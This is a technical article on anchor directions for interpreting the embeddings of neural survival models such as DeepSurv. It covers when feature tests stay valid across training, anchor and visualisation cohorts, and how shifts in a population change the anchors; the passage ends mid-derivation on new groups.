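# When anchor directions estimated on one cohort remain valid on another

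## Anchor directions and the three datasets they involve

An anchor direction is an arrow in a neural network's internal space that points from the average case towards a group of similar cases, or towards cases that share a trait the user has chosen. George Chen (2023) introduced anchor directions in *A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models*, for networks that predict how long patients will survive. Plots along an anchor direction help to describe what the network has learned by connecting its internal numbers to things a doctor would recognise, such as age, cancer status and expected survival.

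The method needs three sets of patients: one to train the network, one to estimate the anchors and one to draw the plots. In the simplest case all three come from the same study. When a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere, the network was trained, and the anchors perhaps estimated, on patients who may be unlike its own.

The word "anchor" has other meanings in machine learning, including if-then rules that explain a single prediction, and reference points. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, for example, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) pull patients with the same outcome towards reference points during training.

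### Survival data and DeepSurv

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, often death. Its main difficulty is that studies end before everyone has had the event. If a patient was alive at the last check-up on day 200, the researchers know only that the patient survived longer than 200 days. Statisticians call such a record censored. Dropping censored records would bias the results, since patients who outlast a study tend to be healthier. Each record therefore holds the patient's features x, an observed time, and a marker showing whether that time ended in the event or in censoring.

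A survival model predicts a curve for each patient, called the survival function. Its value S(t|x) is the probability that a patient with features x lives beyond time t. The curve starts at 1 and falls, and the patient's median survival time is the time when it crosses one half.

The usual score for such models is the concordance index, the share of pairs with a known order that the model ranks correctly. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives an example with three devices. Device A fails after 2 days, device B fails after 10, and device C is still running after 6. A failed before both B and C, but nobody knows whether B or C will last longer, so only two pairs count. A model that expects A to fail before B but after C gets one of the two right and scores 0.5. Random guessing also scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking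 scores 1. Because the index depends only on order, a model can score well even if every survival probability it gives is too high.

DeepSurv is a neural version of the Cox model, a standard tool of medical statistics since 1972. Both work with the hazard, which is the momentary rate of death among patients still alive, and both assume that it splits into two factors:

$$h(t|x) = h_0(t)\, e^{f(x)}$$

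The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for every patient. The risk score f(x) is a single number per patient, and a higher score means an earlier expected death. In the original Cox model, f(x) is a weighted sum of the features. *DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2018) replaces this sum with a deep network. For every death in the training data, the loss compares the score of the patient who died with the scores of all patients still at risk at that time, and training raises that patient's score relative to the others. A separate step then estimates the baseline hazard from the times of death in the training data.

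The assumption is strong because it makes every patient's survival curve a power of one common curve, so two patients' curves can never cross. In the 2024 introduction, Chen recommends Cox models, including DeepSurv, as baselines, but notes that they often fall short of the best accuracy because real data violate the assumption. Anchor directions do not depend on the assumption and work with any neural survival model, although Chen used DeepSurv throughout.

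### The encoder and the embedding space

A network like DeepSurv computes a risk score from a patient's features through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. Chen calls everything before the last layer the encoder, written φ. The encoder turns a raw input x into an embedding φ(x), a vector of d numbers that represents the patient. The encoder stays fixed after training.

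Chen defines the embedding space as the probability distribution of the encoder's output for a patient drawn at random from a given population. People often use the term more broadly, for the set of all vectors the encoder could produce.

An embedding space therefore depends on the population as well as the trained network. If two hospitals run the same network, a given patient would get the same embedding at either. But if one hospital treats mostly elderly patients and the other mostly young ones, they have different embedding spaces. Anchor directions describe the embedding space, so changing the population changes what they describe, even if the model stays the same.

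### Anchors and projections

Chen gives two ways to get an anchor. In the first, a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings of the anchor data into groups. The anchor for cluster j is the mean embedding of its members minus the mean embedding of all the anchor data:

$$\mu_j = \bar{u}_j - \bar{u}$$

The second term, ū, is the centre of mass. Subtracting it puts the average patient at the origin, so the anchor represents how the cluster differs from the average.

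In the second way the user supplies a concept as a set C of examples, for instance the records of female patients. No clustering takes place:

$$\mu_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\phi(x) - \bar{u}$$

The centre of mass for a concept anchor still comes from the anchor data. Chen requires the user to collect the examples independently of the visualisation data, but they need not belong to the anchor data, so the anchor can combine two sources.

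The projection then measures how well a patient lines up with an anchor μ. It is the cosine of the angle between the anchor and the patient's embedding, both measured from the centre of mass:

$$\mathrm{proj}_\mu(x) = \frac{\langle \phi(x)-\bar{u},\ \mu\rangle}{\|\phi(x)-\bar{u}\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

A value of 1 means the patient lies exactly in the anchor's direction from the average, -1 means the opposite direction, and 0 means a right angle to it.

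For example, suppose four patients have the two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (-1, 0) and (-0.8, 0.6), and the first two form a cluster. The centre of mass is (0, 0.3) and the cluster's mean is (0.9, 0.3), so the cluster's anchor is (0.9, 0), which points right. Relative to the centre of mass, the first patient is at (1, -0.3), a vector of length 1.04, and the projection is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. If the second and fourth patients are women, their mean is (0, 0.6), so the anchor for the concept "female" is (0, 0.3), which points up.

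| Patient | Embedding | Measured from the centre | Projection on the cluster anchor | Projection on the "female" anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, -0.3) | 0.96 | -0.29 |
| 2 (female) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (-1, 0) | (-1, -0.3) | -0.96 | -0.29 |
| 4 (female) | (-0.8, 0.6) | (-0.8, 0.3) | -0.94 | 0.35 |

The two women have projections of only 0.35 on the anchor, even though their own embeddings define it. Being female accounts for a small part of how each of them differs from the average, and the rest of the difference is orthogonal to the anchor. A projection therefore doesn't measure membership, and a modest value does not mean that a patient lacks the trait.

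### One anchor from the SUPPORT study

Chen's main illustration uses SUPPORT, an American study of seriously ill adults in hospital. Katzman and colleagues report that 68% of its patients died during the study, half of them within 58 days. Chen's version has 8,873 patients and 14 features, including age, sex, cancer status, the number of other illnesses, vital signs and blood values.

Chen first trained DeepSurv on 70% of the patients and got a concordance index of 0.617 on the rest. This score is modest and close to the 0.619 that Katzman and colleagues reached on the same study, where their linear Cox model got 0.583. The embeddings had ten dimensions.

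Chen took a quarter of the test patients, about 665 people, as anchor data and kept the other 2,000 or so for the plots. Neither set includes training patients, because the encoder depends on all of them, which would make their embeddings depend on one another.

The clustering algorithm uses only embeddings, but the user chooses the number of clusters based on survival times. For each candidate number, Chen runs a log-rank test to check whether each pair of clusters differs in survival, then plots the p-values together. Small p-values indicate that the clusters differ. On SUPPORT, the p-values rose sharply after five clusters, so Chen kept five. Chen describes this as a heuristic without theory behind it, and the result depends on the clustering algorithm. Chen got five with a mixture model made for vectors of length 1, but with an ordinary Gaussian mixture on the same embeddings, the p-values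 stayed low only up to three clusters. The number of anchors is therefore partly the analyst's choice, even within a single cohort.

Chen then uses the anchors to compute a projection for each patient in the visualisation dataset and sorts the values into bins. For cluster 1, the values ran from -0.99 to 0.99 and were split into seven bins of equal width. A feature heatmap has one column per bin and one row per feature value, and each cell's shade shows the share of that bin's patients with that value. From left to right, the patients' age increased, as did the shares with metastatic cancer and with at least one other illness.

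The survival heatmap has the same columns, with time on the vertical axis. Each column shows the average of the model's predicted survival curves for the patients in that bin. For cluster 1, the curve in the last column dropped quickly. Among the tenth of patients with the highest projections on each anchor, the predicted median survival was 46 days for cluster 1, compared with 105, 236, 452 and 1,895 days for the other four clusters. These figures are predictions that don't use the visualisation patients' observed deaths, so the survival heatmap will be wrong on a cohort where the model is wrong.

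Finally, Pearson's chi-squared test ranks the features. For each feature it takes the matching rows of the heatmap as a table of counts and checks whether the feature and the projection are independent. These are the results for cluster 1 at the top and the bottom of the ranking:

| Rank | Feature | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cancer | 2.86 × 10⁻²²⁵ |
| 2 | age | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 3 | number of comorbidities (other illnesses) | 1.91 × 10⁻²⁴ |
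| 13 | respiration rate | 4.54 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 14 | serum sodium | 0.061 |

Thirteen of the fourteen features fall below 0.001. With some 2,000 patients nearly any association will pass a significance test, so the order tells more than the threshold, and Chen recommends the p-values mainly as a ranking. They also depend on sample size, which makes it risky to compare them between cohorts of different sizes.

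The test examines one feature at a time, so it misses combinations. To supplement it, Chen fitted a small decision tree that predicts the projection from the features. For patients without cancer who were younger than 68.44 and had serum creatinine (a marker of kidney function) below 2.55, the tree predicted a projection of -0.63 on the cluster 1 anchor. Chen warns that another split of the data could produce a different tree. All these results are associations, so they don't show that cancer or age causes the network to give a patient a high risk score.

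### A test with known groups

Nobody knows the true groups in SUPPORT, so the dataset can't be used to test whether anchor directions find them. Chen therefore also used images of handwritten digits with artificial survival times, where each digit has its own average survival time. The network was trained on the images and survival times, without the digit labels. It ranked the images by survival time very well, with a concordance index of 0.953.

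The results for the anchors were less consistent. Images of 0, 7 and 9 had high projections on the anchor for the concept "digit 0", which makes sense because those digits have the longest survival times and nearly the same averages. Only images of 5 should have had high projections on the anchor for "digit 5", since no other digit has a similar average, but images of many other digits did too.

Chen suspects that censoring is the cause. About 71% of the fives had censored times, and the other digits that lined up with them all had censoring rates above 35%. When Chen made an anchor using the censored images as a concept, the projections sorted the digits from least to most censored. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because digits with longer survival times are also more censored in this dataset, so the ordering could also reflect survival time. If Chen is right, this matters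 for moving anchors between cohorts. Censoring depends partly on how long a study follows its patients, so an encoder that has learned to represent it may arrange patients partly by how their study was run.

### What the angle leaves out

A projection ignores how far a patient lies from the centre of mass. Dividing by the two lengths puts all patients and anchors on one scale from -1 to 1, but it also means that a patient who barely differs from the average and one who is extreme get the same value if they lie in the same direction. In the small example above, embeddings at (0.1, 0.3) and (5, 0.3) would both have a projection of exactly 1 on the cluster anchor.

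In the worst case, all the information the network encodes is in the distances. Chen proves that if embeddings vary along a single line, every projection is either -1 or 1, because a line has only two directions from any point on it. Real embeddings are rarely that extreme, but the more information is in the distances, the more the projections cluster near -1 and 1.

Chen produced the clumping on purpose with a second SUPPORT model. The first model's encoder ends by dividing each embedding by its length, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. The second model lacked this step. Its concordance index was 0.615, practically the same as the first model's, but many of its projections were near -1 and 1. A heatmap of such projections effectively has two usable columns. The main findings about age, cancer and survival were still visible, since the heatmap can show that patients at one end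 are older than patients at the other, but it cannot show a feature that peaks in the middle.

Fixing the length reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the length is fixed relative to zero, while projections measure from the centre of mass. All four embeddings in the small example have length 1, but measured from the centre their lengths are 1.04 and 0.85, and the projection discards that difference. The embeddings can also crowd together on one side of the sphere. Chen found this in SUPPORT and suggests adding a term to the training loss that spreads the embeddings out. Crowding depends on the cohort as much as on the model, so an encoder that spreads out a varied group of patients could well bunch up a narrower one.

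### Where another population can enter

Each of the three datasets fixes a different part of the final picture.

| Dataset | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Training data | the encoder, the risk scores, and the baseline hazard behind every predicted survival curve |
| Anchor data | the centre of mass, the clusters and their number, and the anchor directions |
| Visualisation data | the projections, the edges of the bins, both heatmaps and the p-values |

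Chen's basic setup draws all three datasets from one population, but any of them can come from elsewhere. Chen also tried a model trained on Dutch breast cancer patients, with both anchors and plots from a German trial. A hospital might instead adopt the model and its published anchors and supply only the patients for the plots. The centre of mass would then describe an average patient whom the hospital may seldom see. Or the hospital might keep its own anchors and plots and switch to a newer model trained abroad.

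The formulas can be computed in all of these cases because they only need vectors of the right length. For each arrangement, we still need to know whether the p-values are still correct, whether the anchor still points the same way, and whether the group it points to exists among the new patients and means the same thing there.

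## What independent data guarantees when the populations differ

A test is statistically valid if its false positive rate is what the analyst states. At the 5% level, a valid test flags at most one in twenty of the features that have no real association with the projection. The test remains valid when the model comes from one country and the plots from another, provided the datasets are independent, but the p-values then support a narrower claim than the plots suggest.

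### A model trained on another population

Chen deals with this in two short appendices. Call the training population Q and the other population P. The argument has three premises:

- The training patients are independent draws from Q.
- The anchor patients and the visualisation patients are independent draws from P. No patient is in both sets, and neither set depends on the training data.
- Every later calculation treats the training data and the encoder as fixed.

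Because the datasets are independent, the anchor and visualisation patients are still independent draws from P when we condition on the training data. The encoder depends only on the training data, so it is then a fixed function, and applying a fixed function to independent draws gives independent draws. The embeddings of these patients therefore all come independently from one distribution, the embedding space of P, which depends on Q only through the encoder.

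A toy encoder shows why the anchor patients must not come from the encoder's training data. Suppose the encoder subtracts the average age of two training patients from each patient's age. If the training patients are 50 and 70, their embeddings are -10 and 10. The two embeddings would sum to zero whatever the patients' ages, so either one determines the other. For new patients, the encoder always subtracts 60, so one patient's embedding gives no information about another's.

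A real encoder makes its outputs for the training patients depend on one another in less obvious ways, so Chen can no longer guarantee the independence that many clustering algorithms assume. The log-rank tests between clusters have a worse problem, because training fits the encoder to the survival times of these same patients, and a flexible network can fit noise. It may put patients who happened to die early close together, so that clusters of training patients differ in survival even if the features contain no information about it.

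### Anchors from one population and plots from another

A hospital that applies published anchors to its own patients violates the second premise, because the anchor and visualisation data no longer come from the same P. Chen does not treat this case. The derivation below extends the paper's argument to it and is not a result from the paper.

Let D be the training data and let A be everything used to construct the anchors, including any concept examples. Let V be the visualisation patients, drawn independently from a target population R. Assume that V is independent of D and A together.

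Once D and A are fixed, so are the encoder, the centre of mass and the anchor μ. The projection is then a fixed function of a patient's features. For any feature j, the pairs

$$\big(\mathrm{proj}_\mu(x_i),\; x_{ij}\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

are therefore independent draws from a single distribution, which is what a test of association needs. If the projection and feature j are independent in R, a test at level α satisfies

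$$P(\text{reject} \mid D, A) \le \alpha$$

The population behind A appears nowhere in this. It could be P, Q or anything else.

The edges of the heatmap bins come from V itself, but they depend only on the projections, so they cannot create an association between the projections and the feature. The chi-squared p-value is an approximation that needs a reasonable number of patients in each cell, and an anchor estimated on another cohort may leave some bins almost empty. A permutation test, which shuffles the feature values among the patients many times, does not rely on this approximation.

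The derivation is a form of sample splitting, where analysts use one part of the data to decide what to test and another part to test it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace the practice back to at least 1975. Their version requires the observations to be independent, but they need not be identically distributed, so a change of population does not invalidate the test. They also point out that analysts can explore the first part however they like, without keeping a record. However, the patients in that part contribute no data to the test.

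The same reasoning sorts out the other arrangements, as long as each test's own assumptions hold:

| Anchor patients | Visualisation patients | Log-rank tests between clusters | Feature tests on the plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| new, from P | other new patients from P | valid | valid |
| new, from P | new, from R | valid | valid |
| the training patients | new | no guarantee | valid |
| new | the same as the anchor patients | valid | no guarantee |

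The third row is useful in practice because another hospital can run valid feature tests with anchors that a developer estimated on the training patients. The log-rank p-values used to choose the number of clusters are still suspect in that case.

The derivation does not require any connection between the anchor and the target cohort, so it would hold equally well for a random vector. Suppose a hospital for male veterans uses an anchor for the concept "female". Its patients' projections onto the anchor will vary, and may well rise with age. A small p-value would then be a correct finding about the projection and age, even though none of the patients is female. The derivation also does not imply that the anchor is associated with the same features as in the source cohort.

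The null hypothesis is also rarely true. The encoder computes the projection from the features, so nearly any feature it uses will be associated with the projection. A feature is usually independent of the projection only if the encoder ignores it and it is unrelated to the features the encoder does use. Analysts therefore rarely need the protection a valid test gives against false positives, and the size of an association matters more than whether one exists.

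### Four ways to lose independence

In medicine, "independent" data often means something looser than statistical independence. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, use the word for data collected separately, for example by different investigators in another place. Two cancer registries can be independent in this sense and still share patients.

If a patient is in both the training and the visualisation data, the encoder has already been fitted to that patient's outcome. If a patient is in both the anchor and the visualisation data, the anchor leans towards that patient's embedding. This can happen even when the embeddings share no common direction. If 50 embeddings point in random directions, each will have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14, with their average, while new random embeddings will have a cosine of about zero. A handful of shared patients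 among hundreds will do little harm, but it is better to identify them by linking the records and then remove them.

Analysts can also lose independence by choosing anchors after they have seen the plots. Suppose an analyst draws the target cohort's heatmaps for 20 anchors and reports the one with the clearest trend in age. If age were unrelated to all 20 and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a similar choice, where an analyst picks the largest of many estimates and reports an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. When there were no real effects, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

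If the analyst fixed the list of anchors in advance, they can correct for all the tests on it. Chen suggests the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure for the features along one anchor. It limits the expected share of false discoveries under any dependence between the tests, so it would also cover several anchors. But if the analyst redefined a concept until the plot looked right, there is no fixed set of tests to correct for, and the analyst needs new patients to test the result.

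Scaling is easier to overlook. Networks usually take standardised features, with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation. If both numbers come from the training data, they are part of the fixed encoder. If someone recomputes them on the pooled anchor and visualisation data, every patient's embedding depends on every other patient, as in the toy encoder. With hundreds of patients, this probably has little effect on the p-values, but its effect on the embeddings may be substantial, since a 75-year-old is encoded as having an average age in any dataset where the mean age is 75. In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) correctly scaled their tumour test samples with the training mean and variance.

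The last case is the most likely to produce badly wrong p-values. Patients from the same hospital tend to resemble one another because they share a neighbourhood, a laboratory and admission rules. Suppose the visualisation data come from ten hospitals with 50 patients each, and a fifth of the variation in both the projection and the feature lies between hospitals. The variance of the estimated association then rises by a factor of roughly 1 + 49 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3, and a test that treats all 500 patients as independent will reject a true null about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

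Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only patients of these ten hospitals, the analyst can treat those patients as independent draws from the mixture of the ten. If it concerns hospitals in general, there are only ten independent units, and the analyst should resample whole hospitals. Shuffling feature values only within each hospital instead tests whether the association exists among patients of the same hospital.

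### Small p-values without any groups

An anchor from clustering is supposed to point towards a group, and tiny p-values will tend to convince readers that the group is real even if it isn't. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, in which a researcher clusters data and then tests whether the clusters differ. Clustering algorithms look for the partition with the largest differences, so they find differences even in pure noise. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) notes that significant differences between clusters could be "just an artifact of the previous clustering step".

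In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Yiqun Chen and Gao (2026) found that an ordinary test rejected a true null in 85% to 100% of their simulated datasets. In one of their examples, the data contain two real groups but the algorithm is told to find three, so it cuts one group in half and the halves look very different. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true value only 37% of the time when there were no groups. Coverage rose to 91% when the groups were strongly separated, because the algorithm found the same groups almost every time, so the choice of clusters hardly depended on noise.

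Sample splitting does not by itself make a test for a difference between clusters valid. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, used points from a single cloud with no groups in it. They clustered one part of the data, assigned each point in the other part to a cluster according to its three nearest neighbours, and tested for a difference in means on the second part only. The p-values were still far too small because, as Neufeld and colleagues explain, the assignment uses the values of the points being tested.

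This result is consistent with the derivation above because the null hypotheses differ, even though a projection also uses the values of the patients being tested. If 515 patients with one normally distributed feature and no groups are split at the mean, the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, or about 30 standard errors. That difference will appear again in any new sample, so a test of whether the feature is independent of the side of the cut correctly rejects independence. In the model used by Gao and colleagues, however, each patient has an underlying mean plus noise, and the null is that the two clusters have the same average underlying mean. That null is true here, because the cut alone produced the difference.

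Feature tests on new patients are therefore valid tests of association, but they provide no evidence that an anchor points to a distinct group. If an algorithm divided a smooth continuum of patients into five groups, the p-values would be as small as those from five separate diseases.

Selective inference methods aim to test the harder null. They compare the observed difference only with datasets on which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters, rather than with all the datasets that could have arisen by chance. The method of Gao and colleagues requires a known noise level for the features. Chen and Gao removed this requirement in October 2026. Their test holds the sample covariance of the patients in the two clusters fixed, redraws the patients at random, and keeps only the redrawn datasets that lead to the same two clusters. It tests a stricter null, that all the patients in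 both clusters share one mean, and it assumes normally distributed data. George Chen's embeddings all have length 1, so they cannot be normally distributed, and the test would be at best an approximation for them.

Other work comes closer to what a table of features requires. Yiqun Chen and Gao developed a test for one feature at a time in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023), and Yun and He extended the approach to several pairs of clusters in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024). Mizui and colleagues then developed a test of whether an original feature, such as a gene's activity, differs between two clusters found in a network's embeddings. In simulations without groups, the unadjusted test's error rate exceeded 5% in every setting, while their test's stayed at or below 5%.

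They also tried the adjusted test on 100 tumour samples from children with low-risk neuroblastoma, a cancer of the nervous system. With two clusters, 22 of 100 genes passed. With three or four clusters, the number dropped sharply, whereas the unadjusted test kept flagging many genes. Nobody knows which genes truly differ, so this example illustrates the correction but doesn't prove that it works on real tumours.

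Like anchor directions, the method has the central premise that the encoder comes from independent data, so the theory does not cover an encoder trained on the patients under test. The method does not fit Chen's set-up as it stands. Its worked-out version needs a piecewise linear network and k-means clustering, but the last step of the SUPPORT encoder, which fixes the length, is not piecewise linear, and a mixture model did the clustering. The worked-out version also assumes normally distributed data with a known covariance, which hospital records with yes-or-no features will not satisfy.

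Another option, data thinning, adds carefully chosen noise to split each measurement into two independent parts, one for clustering and one for testing, but it requires the right statistical model of the measurements. Neufeld and colleagues tested it on 1,000 blood cells of one type, where they expected no differences between clusters. The p-values were better than the unadjusted ones but still too small, probably because the model was wrong. A selective test did reasonably well, but it did much worse after slight changes in how they prepared the cells.

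### Why p-values do not compare across cohorts

Suppose a feature has a p-value of 10⁻¹⁹ in the source cohort and 10⁻⁵ in the target cohort. It is tempting to conclude that the association has weakened, but cohort size alone can explain the gap. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association in a table of counts on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\ c-1)}}$$

Here n is the number of patients, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns. For a table with two rows and two columns, which has one degree of freedom, χ² is simply nV². Chen's splits leave about 1,996 patients for the SUPPORT plots and about 515 for the German breast cancer plots. An association of exactly the same strength gives very different results:

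| | 1,996 patients | 515 patients |
|---|---|---|
| χ² when V = 0.2, one degree of freedom | 80 | 21 |
| p-value | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| typical V of an unrelated feature, 7 bins and 4 feature levels | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The last row shows that V is also imperfect. Chance alone makes it positive, especially in small cohorts, so a fair comparison needs a bias-corrected version with a confidence interval. V also depends on the mix of patients. If nearly everyone in the target cohort is over 70, age varies little, and its association with the projection may shrink even though the encoder treats age as before.

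Ranking features by p-value is safer within one cohort, because every feature is tested on the same number of patients. But a four-level feature and a two-level feature have different degrees of freedom, so the order of the p-values only roughly matches the order of the strengths.

### Log-rank tests and the number of clusters

Royston and Altman raise a related objection to a common practice in survival analysis. Researchers use a published risk score to divide new patients into risk groups, run log-rank tests between the groups, and declare the score validated if the p-values are small. Royston and Altman advise against this because the p-values measure the evidence against "a silly null hypothesis", that the groups have the same survival. In a large enough cohort, the tests will reject that hypothesis for a score with any merit.

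They recommend hazard ratios with standard errors instead. Their example is a Cox model developed on Dutch breast cancer patients. In that cohort, the hazard in the highest of four risk groups was 4.75 times that in the lowest (standard error 0.60). Among German patients, the ratio was 6.33 (standard error 1.54). Unlike two p-values, these ratios can be compared directly, and they show that the score still separated the risk groups in the German cohort.

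Chen also runs log-rank tests between groups, to choose the number of clusters, but the objection seems weaker here because the null hypothesis of equal survival is plausible. The clusters come from embeddings alone, whereas risk groups are divisions of a score built to predict survival. Two clusters can therefore differ in other ways and have similar survival, as seems true of two of the three breast cancer clusters, one with older women and one with younger. Chen uses the tests to help decide whether another cluster adds information about survival, not to prove that the model works.

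Testing after clustering is also less of a problem for survival than for the features. If survival is unrelated to the embeddings within two clusters, it is also unrelated to labels computed from the embeddings alone, so the log-rank test remains valid. But if the analyst uses the p-values to choose the number of clusters, those p-values are no longer valid evidence that the chosen clusters differ.

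The objection still partly holds, because these p-values also depend on sample size, and adding clusters leaves fewer patients in each. SUPPORT provides about 665 anchor patients, and 68% of patients in SUPPORT died. If these anchor patients are split into five equal clusters, and the hazard in one cluster is 1.5 times that in another, comparing those two clusters involves about 181 deaths. The expected χ² is then about 7.4, for a p-value of 0.006. With ten clusters and the same hazard ratio, the comparison involves about 90 deaths and the p-value is 0.05. A sharp rise in the p-values may therefore mean that the new clusters have similar survival, or only that they are small. A larger anchor dataset from the same population would probably support more clusters, so two cohorts can yield different numbers of anchors even if their patients don't differ.

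According to Chen, the log-rank test's p-values are valid if censoring does not depend on the patients' features and the hazards are proportional. Pooling anchor patients from two studies can break the first condition. For example, if one study followed older patients for two years and the other followed younger patients for ten, age predicts censoring. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the p-values may still be valid, but the analyst can no longer assume they are. Hazard ratios between clusters, with confidence intervals, would at least show whether a large p-value reflects similar survival or too few deaths to tell.

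## How a change of population moves an anchor direction

A feature test can be valid for any vector, so a valid test doesn't show whether an anchor estimated on one cohort suits patients in another. For a hospital reusing a published anchor, the useful comparison is between that anchor and the one its own patients would have given with the same encoder. The angle between these two anchors depends on how the populations differ and on chance.

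### Five kinds of shift

Distribution shifts in medical imaging include prevalence shift and covariate shift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for finding early neoplasia in the gullet, discusses prevalence shift, in which a disease is more or less common where doctors use a system than in the data used to develop it. Season and the way a study selects its patients can cause this shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists new scanners and changing patient populations as causes of covariate shift, a change in the model's inputs. When studying anchors, it helps to separate these two causes, because a new population changes which patients are measured, while a new scanner can change the measurements even if the patients are the same.

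| What differs | Example | Effect on the anchors, with the encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | a referral hospital sees more advanced cancers | directions change if there are three or more groups |
| Features within a group | one cluster's patients are ten years older | that cluster's mean moves, which changes every anchor |
| Measurement | a laboratory reports higher values | embeddings move although the patients are the same |
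| Relation between features and outcome | a new drug prolongs survival | none directly |
| Groups in one cohort only | one hospital admits patients with a disease that the other never sees | the centre of mass moves |

A new drug does not change the embeddings, because the encoder computes them from the features alone. The drug can still affect the anchors indirectly, since Chen uses survival times to choose the number of clusters. The model's predicted survival curves would also be out of date.

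### Group proportions

Let m_k be the mean embedding of cluster k and p_k its share of the anchor data. The centre of mass is the average of the cluster means, weighted by these shares. Because the shares sum to 1, the anchor for cluster j is

$$\mu_j = m_j - \sum_k p_k m_k = \sum_{k \neq j} p_k\,(m_j - m_k)$$

The anchor is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors from each other cluster to cluster j, with larger clusters getting more weight.

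With two clusters there is only one such arrow, and μ₁ = p₂(m₁ - m₂), so a change in the proportions can change the anchor's length but not its direction. Many concept vectors in image research are of this type. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean embedding of images that show a concept and subtracts the joint mean of these and a set of random images, which is essentially Chen's construction. The paper shows that with equal numbers of concept and random images, the expected result is proportional to half the difference between the two group means. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists this vector beside the plain difference of means, and on the same images the two always point the same way. However, the random images are themselves a mixture, so a different mixture could still turn the vector.

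With three or more clusters, the cluster proportions affect the direction. Suppose cohorts A and B have the same cluster means, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (-1, 0). The clusters make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the patients in A, and 20%, 10% and 70% in B. The centre of mass is then (0.1, 0.7) in A and (-0.5, 0.1) in B.

| Cluster | Mean in both cohorts | Anchor in A | Anchor in B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
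| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.9, -0.7) | (1.5, -0.1) | 34° |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (-0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.9) | 47° |
| 3 | (-1, 0) | (-1.1, -0.7) | (-0.5, -0.1) | 21° |

The two anchors for cluster 1 have a cosine of 0.83, although no cluster has moved and cluster 1 has the same share in both cohorts. In A, the average patient resembles cluster 2, so the anchor mostly describes how cluster 1 differs from cluster 2, while in B it mostly describes the difference from cluster 3.

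The projections change even more, because the origin moves too. A patient at the mean of cluster 2 has a projection of -0.83 on cluster 1's anchor in A and 0.43 in B. With only two clusters, the anchor keeps its direction, but the origin still moves along the line between them, which changes the projections of patients off that line.

The positions of the clusters limit how far a change in proportions can turn an anchor. With three clusters, each anchor must lie between the two arrows that make it up. For cluster 1 these arrows are 45 degrees apart, so its anchor can't turn further than that. The anchor of a cluster that lies between the others can turn the most. Suppose mild, moderate and severe cases sit at -1, 0 and 1 on a line. In a screening clinic with 60% mild, 30% moderate and 10% severe cases, the centre of mass is -0.5, so the anchor for moderate cases is 0.5 and points towards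 severe disease. In a referral hospital with the reverse proportions, the anchor is -0.5 and points the opposite way, towards mild disease. Both anchors are correct, because moderate cases are sicker than average in the clinic and healthier than average in the hospital.

Biologists have the same problem when they look for genes that distinguish one type of cell from the rest. Bioconductor's *Marker gene detection*, a guide to software for single-cell data, warns that comparing a cluster with the average of all other cells is "sensitive to the population composition". In the worst case, a single type makes up most of the cells and determines the top genes for every other type. The guide therefore compares clusters in pairs.

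The same solution works for anchors, because the arrow m₁ - m₂ does not depend on the proportions. However, five clusters would need ten such arrows instead of five anchors. An analyst who prefers one anchor per cluster could replace the centre of mass with the unweighted average of the cluster means. In the example, both cohorts have the same average, (0, 0.33), and the same anchor for cluster 1, (1, -0.33). But the anchors then depend on how the algorithm divides the population into clusters. If it splits one cluster into two, that part of the population counts twice.

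### Moving groups and new groups

Suppose the proportions stay the same but each cluster's mean moves by some vector δ_k. The same algebra gives the change in the anchor:

$$\Delta\mu_j = \delta_j - \sum_k p_k\,\delta_k$$

If only cluster 1 moves, its anchor changes by (1 - p₁)δ₁, and every other anchor changes by -p₁δ₁. A shift inside one group can therefore alter the anchors of groups whose patients have not changed. If all clusters move by the same vector, the shifts cancel and newly estimated anchors stay the same.

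The formula uses only the means, so the anchors do not move if patients vary more widely around the same means. This is an advantage over concept vectors taken from a classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that zero-mean noise unrelated to the concept does not change the difference of means on average, whereas the weights of a linear classifier tilt away from noisy directions because this separates the two groups better. The proof covers noise in the embeddings, but noise in a laboratory value first passes through a nonlinear encoder, which can turn it into a change of the mean. A clustering algorithm may also form different groups when the data are noisier.

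A new group acts like a change in proportions from zero. If the second cohort contains an extra group with mean m_new and share q, and the others keep their relative sizes, the anchor becomes

$$\mu_j' = (1-q)\,\mu_j + q\,(m_j - m_{\text{new}})$$

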